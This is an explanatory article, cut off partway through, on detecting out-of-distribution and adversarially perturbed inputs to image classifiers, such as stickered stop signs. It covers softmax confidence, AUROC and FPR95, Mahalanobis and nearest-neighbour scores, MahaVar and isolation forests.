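# Out-of-distribution detection for image classifiers under adversarial physical perturbations

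## What out-of-distribution detectors and physical attacks are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the types of road sign. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled training images. They do well on pictures that resemble the training images, but they also assign a class from the list to any other picture. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to identify these other pictures so that the system can reject them or hand them to a person. An OOD input is an image from a different distribution than the training data, while an in-distribution input comes from the same source and the same classes.

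Physical attacks are one reason to want such a check. Someone with no access to the software can still make the classifier return the wrong class by changing the scene in front of the camera with a sticker, a printed pattern or a beam of light. Such a change is called a physical perturbation. Researchers designed most OOD detectors for unfamiliar objects, and they disagree about whether those detectors will flag a familiar object that someone has tampered with.

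### From the camera to a detector score

In the best-known physical attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, arranged to resemble graffiti. The road-sign classifier they targeted labeled it a speed limit 45 sign, the wrong class they had chosen, in every image they took in lab settings and in 84.8% of the video frames they captured from a moving car.

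For each frame, the camera records a grid of pixel values, and software crops out the sign and resizes it to the dimensions the network accepts. The network's layers then transform the pixels step by step. The last layer receives a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the image's features. Images of the same class tend to have similar features, which makes the features useful for more than classification. The trained network that produces them is called the backbone, for example a ResNet (a common convolutional network) or a vision transformer (ViT).

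The last layer turns the features into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives the stickered sign logits of 6 for "speed limit 45", 2 for "stop" and 1 for "yield". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 98%, 2% and less than 1%.

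An OOD detector computes a score $s(x)$ for the image $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) counts the image as in-distribution if $s(x) \ge \tau$ and as OOD otherwise. The score may be computed from the classifier's features, logits or probabilities. The simplest choice is the largest probability, called the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper gave the field its name, and the baseline was still not easy to beat five years later.

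The stickered sign has a baseline score of 0.98. Any threshold that accepts most clean signs will also accept this one, so the car follows a speed limit where it should stop.

The baseline is a post-hoc detector, which works on an already trained classifier without retraining it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that this matters in production, where the overhead of retraining can be prohibitive.

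### Why classifiers can be confident about unfamiliar images

Softmax is part of the explanation. Its probabilities must add up to one over the known classes, so the classifier can't assign any to "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel also point to its use of the exponential. Adding 1 to a class's logit multiplies its odds against every other class by about 2.7, so small differences in logits become large differences in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

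In the same experiment, a randomly chosen real digit still received a higher probability than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. The probability is a poor estimate of the chance that the classifier is right, but ranking images by it helps separate real digits from noise. A detector therefore compares the probability with a threshold set on clean data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, found a more structural cause. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and scale it up by a growing factor $\alpha$. Beyond some point it never leaves its region again, and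 the logits there have the form

$$f(\alpha x) = \alpha V x + a$$

where $V$ and $a$ are fixed. The gaps between logits now grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax probability of the leading class approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting point, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same row of $V$. It follows that no method that looks only at the classifier's output can recognise such inputs. Retraining can help: *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra class rules out arbitrarily high confidence.

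Pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. A stop sign with adversarial stickers is also not far from the training data in their sense, since most of its pixels are those of an ordinary sign. The classifier assigns high confidence to the wrong class because the attacker chose a pattern that raises that class's logit.

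### New objects and new appearances

Researchers who study OOD detection divide departures from the training data into semantic shift and covariate shift. Yang and colleagues define these using the joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ of images $X$ and labels $Y$. Under semantic shift, $P(Y)$ changes because new kinds of object appear, as when a road-sign classifier receives a picture of a cow. Under covariate shift, only $P(X)$ changes because the same kinds of object look different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

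Changes in content and appearance often occur together. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, treat them separately and criticize the standard large tests for mixing them. A common test takes a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and gives it pictures from a dataset of places, which differ from ImageNet in both content and appearance.

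The two kinds of shift call for different behavior. Mainstream OOD detection, as Yang and colleagues describe it, targets semantic shift, where none of the classifier's labels is correct and it should abstain. Under covariate shift, people usually want the classifier to label the image correctly anyway. A stop sign at dusk, or one with real graffiti on it, is still a stop sign, so a useful detector shouldn't reject every dirty sign.

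A patched stop sign does not fit neatly into either kind. Its label puts it under covariate shift, where Yang and colleagues list adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered to cause an error). *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) also lists them there, and places them closer to the training data than any other shift because it treats the alterations as imperceptible. That reasoning does not apply to a patch that anyone can see. The stop sign is a known object, but the patch adds a printed pattern that may resemble nothing in the training set.

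Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, a dataset of patched photographs, say that patched images are out-of-distribution. They argue, without measuring it, that the patch creates a spurious association with the attacker's class, which is likely to push the image away from the pixel combinations found in natural photographs. Lorenz and colleagues, who work mainly with invisible noise, take nearly the opposite position and describe attacked images as altered versions of in-distribution data.

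Some of this disagreement is about words. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) observes that whether something counts as an object or as background depends on the list of classes. Snow and beaches, for example, are scenery in many datasets but classes in ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet. Similarly, a sticker is background for a road-sign classifier but would be an object for a classifier with a "sticker" class. Whether a given detector flags the sign depends on the detector's score, however the shift is labelled.

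### Kinds of physical perturbation

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 150 papers and sorts the attacks by whether the change happens on the object, at the camera, or in the space between.

Most attacks on classifiers change the object. An adversarial patch is a visible, optimised pattern that covers one region of the image and usually has a regular shape. In the original 2017 demonstration, a patch placed next to other objects made a classifier output "toaster" although those objects were still visible. Stickers work similarly but can have irregular outlines and follow a curved surface. Other researchers spread the change over a whole picture, print it and photograph the print. One group made a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from many angles.

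Some physical attacks use light and leave the object itself unchanged. *CAPAA* (2025) describes projector attacks, which manipulate the illumination of a scene. In its demonstration, three classifiers mislabelled a real slow cooker under a projected pattern. Laser beams and shadows have also fooled classifiers. According to Wei and colleagues, strong ambient light weakens these attacks because it washes out the pattern.

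Physical attacks can also use near-infrared light, which many camera sensors detect but human eyes do not. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, February 2026) reports success rates of up to 100% against traffic-sign recognition in real-world tests, some from a moving vehicle.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a translucent sticker with dots over the camera lens, so the same perturbation affects the image of every object in view. The paper also reports another group's finding that the stickered stop signs from Eykholt and colleagues did not fool standard object detectors, which locate objects in a whole scene and are unrelated to OOD detectors. Eykholt and colleagues had claimed only to fool classifiers, though they mention a later extension to one object detector.

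Most published tests use a different attack, invisible pixel noise. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), is a digital attack, which means it changes pixel values directly, without printing or photographing anything. PGD repeatedly computes which small change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, adjusts the pixels in that direction, and pulls the result back within a set limit. In the ImageNet tests by Lorenz and colleagues, the limit was 4/255, so no pixel value could move by more than 4 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The change is too small for people to notice, and it covers the entire image, including the background.

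A physical attacker works under other constraints, which Eykholt and colleagues set out for road signs. The attacker cannot control the background, which shifts as the car approaches. The perturbation has to survive changes in distance, angle, lighting and weather. Printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and the perturbation must be large enough for the camera to register. *VIPA* (2026), another study of projector attacks, likewise states that real image capture easily erases subtle perturbations.

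The typical physical perturbation is therefore localised, strong and visible, although a coloured film over the lens affects the whole picture, and infrared is visible only to the camera. Visibility to people also gives limited protection against attacks. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri note in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that passers-by may mistake a perturbation for decoration, street art or vandalism.

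A digital imitation of a patch falls between noise and stickers. Lorenz and colleagues used a masked version of PGD that alters one 60-by-60-pixel square of an ImageNet photograph, with no limit on how much the pixels change. The result is localised and visible like a real patch, but it doesn't have to work after being printed and photographed from different angles, so such tests provide only partial evidence about physical attacks.

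### How to read AUROC and FPR95

Papers mostly report results using two numbers. The example here uses invented scores for ten images, five clean and five attacked, from a detector that gives higher scores to images that look more normal.

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.72 |
| Attacked | 0.97, 0.85, 0.80, 0.65, 0.60 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random abnormal input scores as more abnormal than a random normal one. The curve plots hits against false alarms at every possible threshold. Five clean and five attacked images make 25 pairs. The attacked image at 0.97 scores below one clean image, those at 0.85 and 0.80 score below four each, and those at 0.65 and 0.60 score below all five. So 19 of the 25 pairs are correctly ordered, which gives an AUROC of 76%, compared with 50% for guessing.

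FPR95 is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. With only five clean images, the threshold has to accept all of them, so a single odd-looking one lowers it to 0.72. Three of the five attacked images score above 0.72 and pass, so FPR95 is 60%. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still miss most attacks at a usable threshold.

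If the five attacked images instead scored 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.92, only 8 of the 25 pairs would be in the right order, so AUROC would fall to 32%, and all five attacked images would pass. An AUROC below 50% means attacked images score as more normal than clean ones.

In practice, attacked images can look more normal to a detector than clean ones. Lorenz and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 classifier. AUROC was 4.08% under PGD and 22.21% under the masked attack on one square, both digital attacks. An AUROC of 4% means that the attacked image looks more normal than the clean one in about 96 of 100 pairs. This is probably because PGD keeps increasing the error after the classifier gets the image wrong, which drives the probability of a wrong class towards 1. Under DeepFool, a digital attack that searches for the smallest change that alters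 the classifier's answer, the same detector's AUROC was 60.76%.

Reversing the rule to flag images that look too normal would raise the PGD figure from 4% to 96%, but it would also lower the DeepFool figure from 61% to 39% and reject the clean images that the classifier is most certain about.

Papers also differ on which class they call positive. Yang and colleagues and Lorenz and colleagues treat normal images as positive, which gives FPR95 the meaning above. If a paper treats attacked images as positive, FPR95 is the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the attacks. In the ten-image example, catching all five attacks means rejecting every image that scores up to 0.97, including four of the five clean ones, so FPR95 is 80% instead of 60%. Reversing both the labels and the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show. Reversing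 only one of them turns 76% into 24%, so an AUROC far below 50% is worth checking against the paper's definitions.

### Three views on whether detection can work

The most optimistic view is that general anomaly scores can detect physical attacks without prior examples of them. Candidates include distance scores, which measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training data; isolation forests, which measure how easily random cuts separate an input from the rest; ReAct, which caps unusually high activations inside the network; and ViM, which combines features and logits. This view rests on the premise, from Pintor and colleagues, that patched images are out-of-distribution.

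Karunanayake and colleagues argue for handling unfamiliar inputs and attacks on the classifier with a single approach, which they call unified robustness. They reason that one mechanism is simpler to secure and maintain than two, and that the two problems may share patterns. An early example is a distance score that Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2018 for both purposes, although it needed different settings for each. Results from Lorenz and colleagues cast some doubt on this view. Of the sixteen post-hoc detectors they tested, they credit only two, both distance scores, with even partial success against digital attacks on ImageNet.

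Others hold that a detector must learn from attacks, or at least suit a particular kind of attack. Zimmer and colleagues found that existing defences largely failed against their infrared perturbations, so they built a detector for that threat. It reached an F1 score, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, of up to 99%. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that defences tend to work against particular attack types and that none covers them all.

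Sceptics argue that neither approach protects against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses knowledge of both the detector and the classifier. Florian Tramèr gave a theoretical argument in 2022 that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report that detectors for autonomous systems are vulnerable to adaptive attacks and have high false-alarm rates. Lorenz and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around every defence, but they do not think resisting adaptive attacks should be the ultimate goal for OOD detectors. They would consider a detector that catches standard attacks to be progress.

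The optimists and those who would train detectors on attacks disagree on two factual questions: whether a physical perturbation changes the features in a way that a general score can detect, and whether a detector trained on known patches will recognise a patch design absent from its training data. The sceptics could accept both points and still object, because they disagree with the others about how much the attacker knows about the detector and how hard it is to make one printed object that fools both the classifier and the detector from every angle and in any light.

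## Measuring distance from the training data

A sticker on a stop sign only has to change a weighted sum of hundreds of features to raise the logit for "speed limit". Many feature vectors would raise it, but few of them resemble those of real speed-limit signs, and a standard attack does not favor those few. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) hypothesizes that because attacks target the classification layer, attacked images should fall in regions of feature space where real images are rare.

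If that is right, a detector needs only a description of where clean training images lie and a way to measure distance from them. The same score should work for a sticker, a projected pattern or a film on the lens. That would be an advantage against physical attacks, because attackers can print new patterns cheaply, while a large collection of photographed attacks is expensive to build.

Patches may be easier to detect by their distance from the training data than invisible noise is, because they can change pixels by any amount. *PatchGuard* (2020) describes a defence that uses networks whose features each depend on a small part of the image. To change such a network's prediction, a patch has to create a small region of abnormally high feature values.

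### The Mahalanobis score

Ordinary distance treats every feature alike, although some features vary widely among clean images of a class and others hardly vary at all. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took this into account by fitting a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) to each class. Write $f(x)$ for the features of image $x$. The fit needs the mean of each class $c$, taken over its $N_c$ training images, and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

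$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^\top$$

The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies around the class means and which features vary together. Under this model, the log of the probability density of a feature vector $z$ in class $c$ is

$$\log p(z \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_c(z) + \text{constant}, \qquad d_c(z) = (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

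Here $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance. The constant is the same for every class because the classes share $\Sigma$, so the class with the highest density is also the nearest. The detector's score is $s(x) = -\min_c d_c(f(x))$, with the minus sign so that normal images score higher.

Lee and colleagues chose this model because of a link to softmax. Applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives

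$$P(c \mid z) \propto \exp\left(\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \beta_c\right)$$

where $\beta_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the data. This is a softmax over logits that are linear in $z$, exactly the form of a network's last layer. They inferred that the features of an ordinary classifier might be Gaussian too. The inference is suggestive at best, since a softmax layer can also sit on top of features with a quite different distribution. In its favour, they found that assigning each image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the original network.

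The term $z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z$ is part of the distance, but it cancels out of the classifier's probabilities because it is the same for every class. A change in the features can therefore raise the distance without changing the probabilities.

In a toy example with two features, $u$ and $v$, stop signs have mean $(0, 0)$ and speed-limit signs have mean $(8, 0)$. Within each class, $u$ has variance 4, $v$ has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a point $(u, v)$ to the stop-sign mean is then $u^2/4 + v^2/0.25$.

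The points $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ both lie at an ordinary distance of 2 from the stop-sign mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are $4/4 = 1$ and $4/0.25 = 16$, and the speed-limit mean is farther from both. If the features were Gaussian, a threshold of about 6 on the squared distance would accept roughly 95% of clean signs. With that threshold, the detector would accept $(2, 0)$ and flag $(0, 2)$.

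Suppose a sticker moves a stop sign's features to $(8, 2)$. If the classes are equally common, the classifier gives "speed limit" a probability of 99.97%, the same as for a typical speed-limit sign at $(8, 0)$, because $v$ has no influence on the choice between these classes. The maximum softmax probability therefore cannot separate the two images, but the Mahalanobis distance is 16 for the attacked sign and 0 for the typical one.

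Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found much the same pattern in a real network. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and sorted the 512 directions of its feature space by how much clean images vary along them. The top nine directions alone gave a classification accuracy of 94.1%, as good as all 512, while the other 503 gave 20.5%. But the 503 were better for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset), with an AUROC of 94.05% compared with 88.09% for the top nine.

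Images attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a digital attack that takes a single step of the kind PGD repeats, also spread more widely than clean images along the directions that the classifier barely uses. An attacker who cares only about the predicted class has no reason to keep the image normal along those directions, but one who knows about the detector does. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector caught every image from a digital attack that ignored the Mahalanobis distance, but a version of the attack that also minimised this distance evaded the detector.

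### Several layers and a nudge to the input

Lee and colleagues improved the basic score in two ways. Input preprocessing changes the image slightly before the detector scores it. The detector finds the nearest class $\hat c$, computes how each pixel affects the distance to it, and moves every pixel a small step $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the distance:

$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x\, d_{\hat c}(f(x))\right)$$

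This is FGSM with a different goal. It helps because the distance usually falls faster for in-distribution images than for OOD ones, which widens the gap between the two groups.

The other improvement uses features from several depths of the network. At the end of each block of layers, the method averages every feature over all positions in the image, fits separate class means and a separate covariance, and computes a score $M_\ell$. The final score is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$. These are the results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN images as the abnormal inputs:

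| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| With input preprocessing | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| With several layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| With both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

Most of the benefit at a usable threshold comes from the additions. The plain distance still accepts nearly half the house numbers as normal.

The full method also did well on attacked images, though all the attacks were digital changes to small pictures. For the same ResNet, AUROC ranged from 91.6% for DeepFool to 99.9% for FGSM. For these figures, Lee and colleagues fitted the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$ by logistic regression on examples of the same attack, using a tenth of the test images. When they fitted the weights on FGSM alone, AUROC stayed at 98.9% for a repeated version of FGSM but fell to 78.1% for DeepFool.

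Detection of unfamiliar objects also depended on examples. Lee and colleagues normally tuned the method on 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they were testing. They also tried tuning it on FGSM-altered images instead, which requires only in-distribution data. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset, this change reduced the share of SVHN images caught from 91.9% to 41.9%, at a threshold that accepts 95% of clean images.

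The claim that distance works without examples of attacks therefore applies to the single-layer score, while the strongest results of 2018 came from a method that used such examples. Because the layer weights cannot be chosen properly without known OOD examples, *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) uses one layer near the end of the network. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) keeps several layers but needs no weights. It converts each layer's distance into a p-value, the share of clean images with a distance at least as large, and combines the p-values with a standard statistical test. This improved on the original detector by 2.82%, without input preprocessing.

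### Why the choice of layer matters

Early layers compute features such as edges, colours and fine textures from small areas of the image. Later layers combine these features across the whole image and keep mainly what separates the classes. An odd object that has no bearing on the class can therefore stand out more in the early layers than in the later ones.

In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) showed that the best layer for measuring the distance depends on the anomaly. They pasted grey squares covering 5% to 10% of the image at random positions on chest X-rays. The distance detected the squares best in early layers of a ResNet and did poorly at the last hidden layer, where most researchers measure it. White rings were easiest to detect at a different depth, and the layer weights that worked best for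 one shape made detection of the other worse.

The same thing happened with real differences. For a network trained on X-rays without medical devices, AUROC on patients with pacemakers was 57.1% at the last hidden layer and 75.1% at the best layer. For patients of a sex absent from the training data, the figures were 55.6% and 72.2%, with a different best layer. Choosing the best layer in each case required examples of the images to be detected.

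The grey squares are about the size of the square that Lorenz and colleagues attacked on ImageNet, which covers about 7% of a standard 224-by-224-pixel input. Unlike a grey square, an adversarial patch must alter the late features to change the class. Late layers should therefore carry some trace of a patch, although the attack also pushes those features towards a real class. Early layers may respond to the unfamiliar print itself, but averaging over positions weakens that response, because a sticker that covers 2% of the picture directly affects only about 2% of the positions.

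Early layers also react to harmless changes. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation* attributes the effect of JPEG compression mainly to these layers, and argues that pooling distances from several depths should suppress that effect and make the attack easier to detect. Rain, glare and motion blur probably cause similar problems for a camera on a car.

Anthony and Kamnitsas propose placing separate detectors at four depths and raising an alarm if any one of them fires. On the pacemaker and unseen-sex tasks together, this method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on normal and abnormal images) of 71.4%, against 68.1% for the best weighted sum. They chose the thresholds using the same two tasks, so 71.4% is an upper bound. Adding detectors also increases false alarms. If four detectors each accept 95% of clean images and err independently, only 81% of clean images pass all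 four.

### Subtracting what all classes share

The plain Mahalanobis distance often fails on near-OOD inputs, which are new objects that resemble the known ones. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to features that all classes have in common. They gave CIFAR-10 images to a classifier trained on CIFAR-100. Known and new objects differed clearly in the 120 directions with the largest variance but hardly at all in the rest, which still contributed a large part of the total distance and obscured the difference.

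Their relative Mahalanobis distance fits one more Gaussian, to the whole training set without regard to class, and subtracts the distance $d_0$ to it:

$$d^{\text{rel}}_c(z) = d_c(z) - d_0(z)$$

The detector again takes the smallest value over the classes. Directions that are the same in the class model and the overall model contribute about equally to both terms and cancel. In the CIFAR test, AUROC rose from 75.0% to 81.1%. The benefit depends on the features. With a pretrained ViT, AUROC rose from 67.2% to 79.9%, but after further training of that ViT on CIFAR-100, the plain distance did slightly better, at 94.4% against 93.1%.

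This correction may be a poor choice for tampered images. In the two-feature example, the whole training set has mean $(4, 0)$, variance 20 along $u$ (the spread within classes plus the gap between them), and variance 0.25 along $v$. The table adds a new kind of sign whose features fall halfway between the two classes.

| Image | Features | Probability of "speed limit" | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
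| Typical speed-limit sign | (8, 0) | 99.97% | 0 | −0.8 |
| Stop sign with sticker | (8, 2) | 99.97% | 16 | −0.8 |
| New kind of sign | (4, 0) | 50% | 4 | 4 |

The plain distance flags the stickered sign but not the new sign. The relative distance flags the new sign but gives the stickered sign the same value as a clean one, because the subtraction removes everything unusual about $v$. Kamoi and Kobayashi found traces of FGSM in such low-variance directions.

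Results on real networks are mixed. Lorenz and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to measure detection of the masked attack on one square of an ImageNet photograph, and found an AUROC of 90% for the plain distance and 51% for the relative distance. On CIFAR-10, however, the relative distance scored higher.

### Nearest neighbours instead of a Gaussian

Both Mahalanobis scores depend on the Gaussian model, which real features often violate. Kamoi and Kobayashi point out that softmax layers compare features mostly by angle, so each class tends to stretch outwards from the origin in its own direction. A single shared covariance cannot describe this shape. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that feature vectors in several ImageNet models vary in length far more than the Gaussian model allows, so images with short feature vectors pass as normal. Scaling all vectors to length one reduces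 the problem.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the model altogether. The features they examined had failed a standard test of normality. Their k-nearest-neighbour (KNN) score scales each feature vector to length one, $z = f(x)/\lVert f(x) \rVert$, and measures the ordinary distance to the stored vectors of all training images. It then sorts these distances and takes the $k$-th smallest:

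$$s(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

With $k = 1$, a single unusual training image, such as a stop sign covered in graffiti, could make a tampered sign look normal. With a larger $k$, the sign looks normal only if it is similar to at least $k$ training images. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 1{,}000$ for ImageNet.

Leaving out the scaling raised FPR95 by 61 points on ImageNet. In-distribution images tend to have longer feature vectors in the networks studied, so without it even two clean images can lie far apart.

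On ImageNet with an ordinary ResNet-50, KNN had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. It accepted 11% of close-up photographs of textures as normal, but 78% of pictures of places. The texture result is more encouraging for catching printed patterns, although a picture filled with texture is much easier to detect than a patch on a familiar object. KNN did worse than the Mahalanobis distance in a test on CIFAR-10, where it accepted 28% of SVHN images, compared with 9%.

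### What the scores cost

KNN does not assume that features are Gaussian, but it needs more storage than the Mahalanobis distance. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features for each, so storing them takes roughly 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The class means and covariance for the Mahalanobis distance take about 25 megabytes. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of the training images worked just as well, with an FPR95 of 54.3%, which reduces the storage to around 100 megabytes. Even with the full set, KNN is fast, taking 10 milliseconds per image, compared with 36 for the Mahalanobis distance and 7 for the softmax baseline. All these distance scores need features from the training images, so someone who downloads a classifier without its data cannot set them up directly.

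The Mahalanobis distance needs little storage, but its covariance matrix is hard to estimate well. For 2,048 features, the matrix has about two million distinct entries. The formula divides by the variance in each direction, so small errors matter most where the variance is tiny. If the estimated variance is half the true value, that direction's contribution to the squared distance doubles. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the evidence of attacks in these same low-variance directions.

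There are rarely enough images to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class, although separate matrices would fit the data more closely. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few to compute an invertible covariance matrix for 512 features. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* reports that its Mahalanobis detector degraded severely on CIFAR-100 with separate covariances. Better estimates of the shared matrix help. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the matrix dynamically, which raised average AUROC on near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8% with a ResNet-18.

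### What MahaVar adds

The Mahalanobis score keeps the distance to the nearest class and throws the others away. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use them too. They observed that a clean image is usually close to one class and far from all the rest, so its class distances have a high variance. An OOD image tends to be fairly far from every class, which gives a lower variance. Their score, computed on features scaled to length one, rewards high variance:

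$$s(x) = -\min_c d_c + \alpha \cdot \text{Var}_c(d_c)$$

For example, two images might both be at distance 10 from their nearest class, with the first at distance 50 from each of three other classes and the second at distance 20 from each. The variances of their distances are 300 and 18.75. With $\alpha = 0.05$, their scores are 5 and about −9, while the plain Mahalanobis score would be −10 for both.

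Kim and Yoon explain the pattern by neural collapse, the tendency of well-trained networks to pack each class tightly around its mean and to space the class means evenly. Spacing 1,000 class means perfectly evenly requires at least 999 feature dimensions. The ViT they tested has 768, and the variance term raised its AUROC by only 0.3 points, compared with about 1.2 points each for a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer.

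On ImageNet, the average AUROC over these three backbones was 80.2% for the original Mahalanobis distance, 87.8% after scaling the features, and 88.6% after also adding the variance term. FPR95 fell from 62.9% to 47.4% and then to 44.7%. The variance alone had an AUROC of only 59.9%. The weight $\alpha$ also needs tuning, which Kim and Yoon did on a validation set that included OOD images.

A successful attack may produce the pattern that MahaVar counts as a sign of a familiar image, because it brings the image closer to one wrong class than to any other. In the two-feature example, without scaling, the class distances are 0 and 16 for the typical speed-limit sign and 16 and 32 for the stickered stop sign, so the variance is 64 in both cases. Scaling to length one could restore some difference, because unusual content then takes up part of the fixed length and leaves less for the class evidence.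 Kim and Yoon tested only unfamiliar images, without attacks. The variance term improved results on four of their five ImageNet test sets. The exception was the set of texture photographs, which is the closest of the five to a printed pattern.

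## Isolation forests on classifier features and image fragments

An isolation forest detects unusual data by splitting the data at random places and counting the splits needed to isolate each point, without measuring any distance. A point far from the others usually needs only a few splits, while a point surrounded by others needs many. *Isolation Forest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2008) proposed the method for data of any kind. Like the basic distance scores, it needs no examples of attacks.

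Researchers have applied isolation forests to tampered images in two ways, either comparing the whole image with clean images or comparing each part of the image with the rest of it.

### How the forest computes a score

The forest is a collection of trees. To build a tree, the algorithm draws a small random sample of the data and repeats these steps:

1. Pick one feature at random.
2. Pick a random value between the smallest and largest values of that feature in the current group.
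3. Split the group into the points below that value and the points above it.

The algorithm splits each new group in the same way until the group holds a single point, all its points are identical, or the tree reaches its maximum depth. By default, *IsolationForest* in the machine-learning library Weka builds 100 trees from 256 points each. The usual maximum depth is the base-2 logarithm of the sample size, which is 8 for 256 points.

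Suppose 255 images have values between 0 and 10 for some feature, and one tampered image has a value of 20. If the algorithm picks this feature first, it cuts at a random value between 0 and 20. Half the time the cut lands above 10 and isolates the tampered image, while no single cut can isolate an image with a value of 5.

To score an image $x$, the algorithm follows it down each tree and counts the cuts. This count is the path length $h(x)$. If several points remain together at the maximum depth, the algorithm adds an estimate of how many more cuts they would need. It then averages the path lengths over all trees and converts the average $E(h(x))$ into a score:

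$$s(x) = 2^{-E(h(x))/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H(n-1) - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of points per tree, and $H(i)$ is approximately $\ln i + 0.5772$. The term $c(n)$ is the average path length in a random tree of $n$ points, so an image of average depth scores 0.5. For $n = 256$, $c(n)$ is about 10.24, so an average depth of 5 gives a score of about 0.71 and a depth of 12 gives about 0.44. If 8 cuts leave an image grouped with 10 others, its depth is about 12, because $c(11)$, which is about 4, is added to the 8 cuts. High scores indicate abnormal images, the reverse of the convention for the distance scores.

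The method needs few computing resources because its samples are small. Liu, Ting and Zhou report that its running time grows only linearly with the amount of data and that it needs little memory. A forest with the default settings has at most 51,100 nodes, so it takes far less storage than a nearest-neighbour detector.

### Too many features, and cuts in the wrong direction

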